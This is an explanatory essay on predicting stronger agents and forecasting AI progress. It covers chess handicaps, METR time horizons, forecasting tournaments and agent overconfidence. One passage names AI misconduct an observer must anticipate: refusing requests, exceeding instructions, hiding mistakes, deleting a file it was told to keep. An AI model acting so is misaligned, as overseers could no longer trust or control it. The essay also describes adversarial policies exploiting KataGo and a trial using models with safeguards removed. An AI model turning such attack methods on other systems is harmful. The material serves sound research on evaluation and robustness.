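The 1100 model was 7 percentage points worse than the 1900 model at predicting the strongest players' moves, while the 1900 model was only 3 points worse than the 1100 model at predicting the weakest players' moves. Predicting a stronger player may be harder than predicting a weaker one, although the rating gap between model and players may not have been the same in both cases. The 1100 model still predicted almost half of the stronger players' moves.

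*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment in which four chess grandmasters attempted puzzles chosen to illustrate ideas that AlphaZero used and people might not know. They attempted one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's analysis of it, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. Together they found AlphaZero's move in about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and 24 of 52 afterwards. The player with the lowest initial score went from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another gained only one puzzle.

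The experiment had no comparison group, so the second set may have been easier. But the improvement resembles that of the weaker Barcelona students after their tutorial, and suggests that even the best players can learn something about how a stronger player chooses moves. The grandmasters' task was to find the best move, not to predict AlphaZero's. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then rejected it, so they might have scored higher if they had been trying to predict it.

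In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a square where an enemy pawn could advance and attack it, planning to retreat the bishop after the pawn advanced. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster understood that the pawn's advance had left a weakness. The extra moves also let AlphaZero later give up its queen for two lesser pieces. Chess players learn not to make that trade, so an observer who relied on that rule would have rejected the winning plan.

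### How much material offsets a gap in skill

Handicap games test outcome prediction more directly. In the chess forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Larry Kaufman (lkaufman), the grandmaster who runs the handicapped versions of Leela, reported that Nakamura had lost a blitz match 9.5 to 4.5 to the version without a rook. Nakamura had already lost 14 to 2 to the version without a knight, and he was surprised that the larger handicap didn't make more difference.

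The extra rook did help, raising his share of the points from about 13% to 32%. Kaufman notes that the program had better hardware this time. Still, one of the world's best players misjudged how much an extra rook would help him, despite his recent experience with the program.

How much a rook is worth depends on how long the human has to think. Leela Chess Zero reports that the rook-odds version won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, a performance equivalent to a rating of 2909. In the slow games in Jerusalem, its performance was equivalent to 2321. The program played at blitz speed in both, so the extra time helped only the humans. Kaufman estimates that a person needs the following rating to score half the points in slow games:

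| Handicap | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Two knights | About 2000 |
| Rook | About 2400 |
| Knight | About 2600 |

The estimate for a rook is higher than the program's performance in Jerusalem because Kaufman thought the young players there were better than their ratings. The figures for the other handicaps are much less certain, because Jerusalem had only two games at knight odds and five at two-knight odds. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman congratulated the grandmaster Joel Benjamin on winning a slow match with an extra knight. The program scored evenly when it started without its kingside knight, but struggled without the queenside one.

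A player with a material advantage also has to turn it into a win. In Jerusalem, nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. In the later blitz games where the program gave up its queen for a knight, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, according to the Leela Chess Zero project. The program often closed up the position so that the human had to give back material to make progress. A forecaster who knew only the size of the handicap would have missed how many chances the human had to go wrong.

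### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go have been far stronger than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. KataGo was calculating far enough ahead in those games to play at a superhuman level.

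This program, called an adversary, wins by tricking KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It learned this by playing repeatedly against an unchanging copy of KataGo. When considering a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply. This is much like Legg's sequence generator, which defeats a predictor by running it first.

After the adversary had found the trick, others could use it without a copy of the program they were playing. Human experts learned it and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs that the trick defeats. More thinking time was only a partial defence, because the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

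KataGo's losses show that a failure may reveal little about an agent's general ability. KataGo fails to detect a danger to the ring that an amateur can see, yet it would easily beat that amateur in a normal game. But the losses also refute the limit judgement that no player so weak could beat KataGo, which its record had seemed to support.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

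- KataGo's developer trained it on positions where the trick works. It learned to beat the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another found a different trick, which won 91% of games against an earlier version with much less calculation.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate amount of calculation, using less than 5% as much computing power for its training as the defender had used.
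- They built a program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. It played at a professional level and had the same weakness.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily see what these variations have in common, but the programs had to learn to defend against each one. An observer might reasonably have expected a superhuman player to generalise from thousands of examples as well as a beginner does from one explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training programs mainly against themselves, because a program that never tries the ring gets no practice defending against it. The adversaries became less effective when the defended programs calculated further ahead, and every adversary had access to the program it was attacking.

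### Outplaying the players in the training data

Chess programs that learn from human games can play better than the people who played them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks only to imitate games between people. When they changed how the networks chose moves from their predictions, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500.

The setting they changed is called the *sampling temperature*. At a normal temperature, the program plays each move about as often as people do. At a low one, it nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability. Suppose 50% of players find the right move in some position, 30% play one mistake and 20% play another. A program that copies these proportions goes wrong half the time, but one that always picks the most common move gets the position right every time.

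As with the student who followed the majority of three teachers, this works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the low-temperature program will always fall for it. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement in a network trained on players rated up to 1500, and attributed this to less variety in its training games. Their experiment therefore shows that an imitator can surpass its sources, but not that it can do so without limit.

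### What people expect of language models

Chess players have ratings to guide them, but someone deciding whether to trust a language model with a task often has only a few of its earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from such answers. Participants saw whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged how likely the answer to another was to be right.

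People generalised in consistent ways that a computer model could predict, but language models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. This can happen because impressive answers encourage people to trust a model with more. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and people trust it with none of those it gets wrong. Another answers 90% correctly, but people trust it with everything. The second model causes more mistakes because people rely on it for the 10% of questions it gets wrong. This result is from 2024 and concerns the models of the time, but the example applies whenever ability grows faster than people's knowledge of its limits.

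In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models on questions of varying difficulty. On average, the models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the best models made mistakes in every range of easy questions, and people could not reliably spot those mistakes. Older models often avoided answering difficult questions, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. An observer who relied on non-answers as a sign that a question was too hard for the model would therefore have had less warning with the newer models.

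Difficulty is a better guide when broken down by what makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or logical reasoning they require. They used these ratings and the results of 15 language models to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. Their method did better than predictors that used only the question's text, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. An observer who can't do a task may still be able to rate its demands and use those ratings to predict whether a model will succeed, if the scales cover whatever makes the task hard for the model.

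### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof of a basic limit. They tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

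The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as co-author. It argued that the test had measured how much the models could write out, and that some had written that they were stopping the list of moves to keep the answer short. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

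The limit on output doesn't seem to explain all the failures. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that they process, which is room for about 6,400 moves if a move takes about ten tokens. The solution for 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, so it wouldn't fit. But models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution takes only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. They could have written that solution twice, once in the reasoning and once in the answer, with plenty of room left.

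A long solution also leaves many chances for error. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake, a model must get each move right 99.93% of the time. Failing to do this is a limitation, but it doesn't show that the model has failed to understand the puzzle. Most people would also make a mistake if they had to write down a thousand moves without a physical puzzle.

The reply was clearly right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so failures on those versions are not evidence of any weakness in the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, even though it solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31. Neither limited space nor an impossible puzzle can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues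 suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training.

The program-writing test removed a suspected obstacle, as Firestone recommends, and the models succeeded. But the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with published solutions, so they may have reproduced a memorized program. The dispute therefore supports only the conclusion that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in writing, and at some short, less familiar ones. It doesn't establish that such models can't reason, or what they could do when free to write and run code.

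### Asking agents to predict their own success

An observer could avoid much of this guesswork if AI agents could accurately estimate their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. After an agent finished, a second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the work was correct.

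| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If Gemini had given 77% for every task, its Brier score would have been 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Its estimates averaged 99% before any work had started. Gemini was even more confident about GPT's solutions than its own, so favouring its own work doesn't explain its overconfidence. GPT rated its own solutions more highly than those of other models, but was too confident about both.

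Agents can also be too pessimistic. When Claude judged work that was three quarters finished, its average estimate of the chance of success fell to 17%, below its actual success rate. The lower estimates were no more useful as a warning, because Claude's confidence fell about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail.

The estimates also did little to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each, GPT's reviewer would rate the correct one higher 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs first made their estimates more realistic. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini recognise the correct solution, raising their figures to 64% and 57%, but with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance.

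An observer who knows how often an agent has succeeded before can correct the agent's overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates to fit its results, which almost eliminated the average error. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the observer would know roughly how many of the next hundred solutions would work but still have little idea which ones.

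## Forecasts of AI compared with what happened

Correcting GPT's overconfidence required a record of how its earlier estimates had turned out. Researchers now have a similar record for people who forecast AI. Some forecasters wrote down years ago what they expected AI systems to achieve by certain dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts against the results.

### Test scores

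In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends, including progress in AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known when it was written.

Three of these questions concerned language models' scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). Another asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

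| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95 if it happens, where 1 is the worst possible score. Over all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group.

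The same people were too optimistic about clean technology, so they did not generally underestimate new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

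Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. The institute notes that the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### Time horizons

A test score can't go above 100%, so it stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without this ceiling. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty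 by how long a person would take, not how long the model takes.

To find the horizon, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR takes the model's average success rate on each task and fits a logistic curve. If a task takes a person time t, and the model's 50% horizon is h, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

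*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours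 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This was above the public's forecast and less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. The experts were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, and it is too early to say whether they were right.

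A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on it being above about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already seemed much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

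METR published new measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the result was still near the top of her original range. Her revised guess would have been too high, at least up to that point. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the old and new figures may not be strictly comparable.

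The panel also appears to have underestimated progress in programming, though the evidence comes from a very small test. In late 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was on problems from the third quarter of 2025. Scores on later sets could be lower, but the institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more.

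A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast 14%, or about two problems, so they underestimated the model by about three. With so few problems, a result that came five years early is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020, Cotra published a much longer-range forecast, known as Bio Anchors, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then estimated how fast the AI industry's *effective compute* would grow, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. Her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s.

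Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report with later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. She mainly underestimated how quickly better algorithms would make training more efficient. She expected about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of roughly 70% a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, and she expected slower progress on general ability. But according to the review, later research found that efficiency had been improving slowly on the old image task, because researchers had already made the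 easy gains, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of the model.

Small differences in yearly growth add up over time. Suppose that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of today, and that the amount of computation itself grows 3.6 times a year, as the later data suggest:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
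|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| 1.7 times (the image study) | 6.1 times | 15.3 |
| 3.0 times (the later estimate) | 10.8 times | 11.6 |

The trillion is only an illustration, but it shows how a forecaster can be right about how a technology will progress and still be wrong by years about the date. We can check Cotra's assumptions against data, but not yet her date. The review calls the 2050s implausible by comparing her forecast with more recent ones.

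### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading general forecasters, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about what to do when laboratory experiments go wrong. Most said after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

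The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% chance per year that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team on the test.

Later in 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether AI helped beginners do the laboratory work itself. It gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and very few instructions. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, all of which are steps towards reconstructing a dangerous one. Everyone could use the internet, and Active Site randomly chose who could also use language models. It removed the biological safeguards from some of the models.

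Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people in each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
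| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, so the difference means little. But the trial was large enough to count against the forecasts. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4%. If the true rate had been 10%, that chance would have been about 11%, so the models may still have helped a little.

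The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but much of their error came from overestimating what beginners could do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual share. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it, but there were only 17 of them, so their median could easily have been different.

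Experts underestimated the models by at least five years on the written test but overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. A model that can explain why a cell culture has died can help only if the beginner notices the problem, describes it correctly and can carry out the advice. After seeing the results, forecasters expected only 7% of people with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

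### Experienced programmers

Experts also overestimated AI in a trial of professional programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the trial, also predicted the overall effect. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and results were as follows:

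| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers did the work themselves and still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Using a tool therefore doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken estimate of how much it helps, especially if nobody measures how long the work would have taken without it.

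The measured slowdown was uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn that it applies to experienced developers working on projects they know well, using the tools of early 2025. Fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI code editor before.

METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a 9% slowdown. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because people who expected the most from AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The true saving was therefore probably larger.

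The developers did seem to have some idea of which tasks AI would help with. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

Surveys still produce much larger figures. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. AI can save people a lot of time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart, without adding much value. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

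### Three verdicts on AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from early 2025, made predictions with specific dates for several kinds of progress, and was more accurate about some than others.

The scenario's authors graded it in February 2026. According to Observer (2026), they estimated that progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had expected. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take 18. They moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

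The AI Futures Project soon moved some of its forecast dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of time horizons. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more.

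METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in its own research. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the scenario a more favourable verdict, judging this progress to be several months ahead of it. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

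METR's figure is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

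### Naam's comparison with real research tasks

Ramez Naam gave the least favourable verdict later in November, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI succeeds at research tasks inside their companies. From this data, Naam calculated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

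Forecasters who extrapolated from benchmark scores estimated horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the gap for the original *AI 2027* scenario at a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR estimates how long a task would take a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten reduces the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold. If horizons double every four months, the reduced gaps represent about seven or eight months of progress, and the full gaps 20 or 21 months. Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

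A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates by a fixed time. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is harder to establish from records of ordinary use. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, even among tasks that take a person the same amount of time. The success rate at each length could then stay the same despite the improvement. METR's trials had a similar problem when developers changed which tasks they submitted.

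METR's findings at Anthropic and Naam's findings could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a researcher has many 16-minute tasks, and an AI system does 80% of them correctly. If giving the instructions and checking the result takes two minutes, and the researcher redoes the failures by hand, each task takes the researcher an average of 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.2 minutes. The researcher finishes the tasks about three times as fast, even though the system can't reliably do anything longer. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working independently.

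Other evidence supports Naam's point that benchmarks leave out much of what real work involves. Witkin notes that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and seldom penalised mistakes. For their November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

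### Which way forecasters err

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and overestimated how much it would help people with real work. Developers can train models on checkable tasks by rewarding correct answers over millions of attempts, but this is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction or rescuing a cell culture.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lets us compare subjects while keeping the forecaster the same. In January 2026, Cotra chose a task in each of five areas that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She judged their progress in August, with help from two AI models:

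| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from it |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | No |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | No |
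| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Yes | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably |

If Cotra is well calibrated, about four of the tasks she gave an 80% chance and one of those she gave a 20% chance should be complete by December. By mid-August, about three and one were already complete. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

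Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours finding underestimates. A forecast that a record will reach 3.4 hours by December can be proved too low in May, but it can't be proved too high until December. A collection of forecasts scored early will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. This applies to the panel's forecasts of time horizons and programming scores, and to every expert forecast that put some achievement after 2030.

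Early scoring can't explain all of the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute scored every question with a known answer in its 2022 tournament, and found that forecasters had underestimated AI and overestimated clean technology. The forecasts for the developer and biology trials were also complete before anyone knew the results, but they overestimated AI. People may have heard about these two trials partly because the results were surprising, but a surprisingly large benefit would have been just as likely to attract attention.

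The superforecasters' errors on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. A forecaster who misjudged the rate of improvement once would have been wrong four times. The superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but only if the results had been unrelated. A more recent post on Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the underestimates since 2022 as one large correlated error of this kind, and expect future forecasts to be more accurate.

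Others quoted in the post suspect that the method is flawed. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, which works well for elections but may fail when a technology is improving exponentially. In a recent example from the post, superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, in 2026. The post also says that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but have underestimated AI progress too. If the method is at fault, forecasters will keep underestimating AI progress until they change it, whereas a single error would be little reason to expect another.

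Few people have scored forecasts of AI's effects on society. An Observer commentator criticised *AI 2027* for placing economic disruption at the end of 2026, even though young workers were already struggling to find jobs. In late 2025, unemployment was 5.7% among recent American graduates and 4.4% overall. These figures don't show how much of the difference AI caused. The institute's panel expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040, a forecast that will take years to check.

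Some forecasts of this kind are almost impossible to score. Suppose one person gives a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 and another gives 1.5%. If none happens, their Brier scores will differ by only about 0.0002, although the second person thought the epidemic five times as likely. In its 2022 tournament, the institute found that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought various catastrophes were. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore little help in deciding whose estimates of the larger risks to believe.

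### Forecasting progress and predicting an agent

Most of these forecasts concern either the best AI system built by some date or the average result of many attempts. Individual surprises partly cancel out in such figures, which helps explain why extending a trend works as well as it does. For example, if one company's model does worse than expected, another company's may still break the record.

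Forecasting how capable AI systems will become is different from predicting what one system will do. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone who had forecast its time horizon perfectly would still not know whether its next attempt at any of the other ten would succeed.

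A benchmark also sets the goal in advance and measures how well the system pursues it. Outside a test, the observer may need to predict whether the system will refuse a request, exceed its instructions or hide a mistake, which depends on its aims as well as its capability. None of the scored forecasts here covered such behaviour. The finding that experts underestimate test scores is a good reason to raise the next forecast of a test score, but not to change an estimate of whether a particular system will delete a file it was told to keep.

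## What tests and incidents revealed about AI systems

### Why a test score is a lower bound

If an AI system completes a test task without cheating or having memorised the answer, it can do that task at least some of the time. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the prompting, tools, training or computing time it needed. Its score is therefore a *lower bound* on its capability. Using these resources to bring out what a system can do is called *elicitation*. Better prompting or tools can raise a score without any change to the model.

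Suppose testers try a model in n different set-ups and get the scores s₁ to sₙ. If all the successes are genuine, then:

capability ≥ the highest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

Trying another set-up can raise this bound but can't lower it. To claim that the model can do no better, the testers would have to rule out every set-up they haven't tried. Scores also vary by chance, so the highest of many tends to slightly overstate the model's ability.

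### Two scores for the same model

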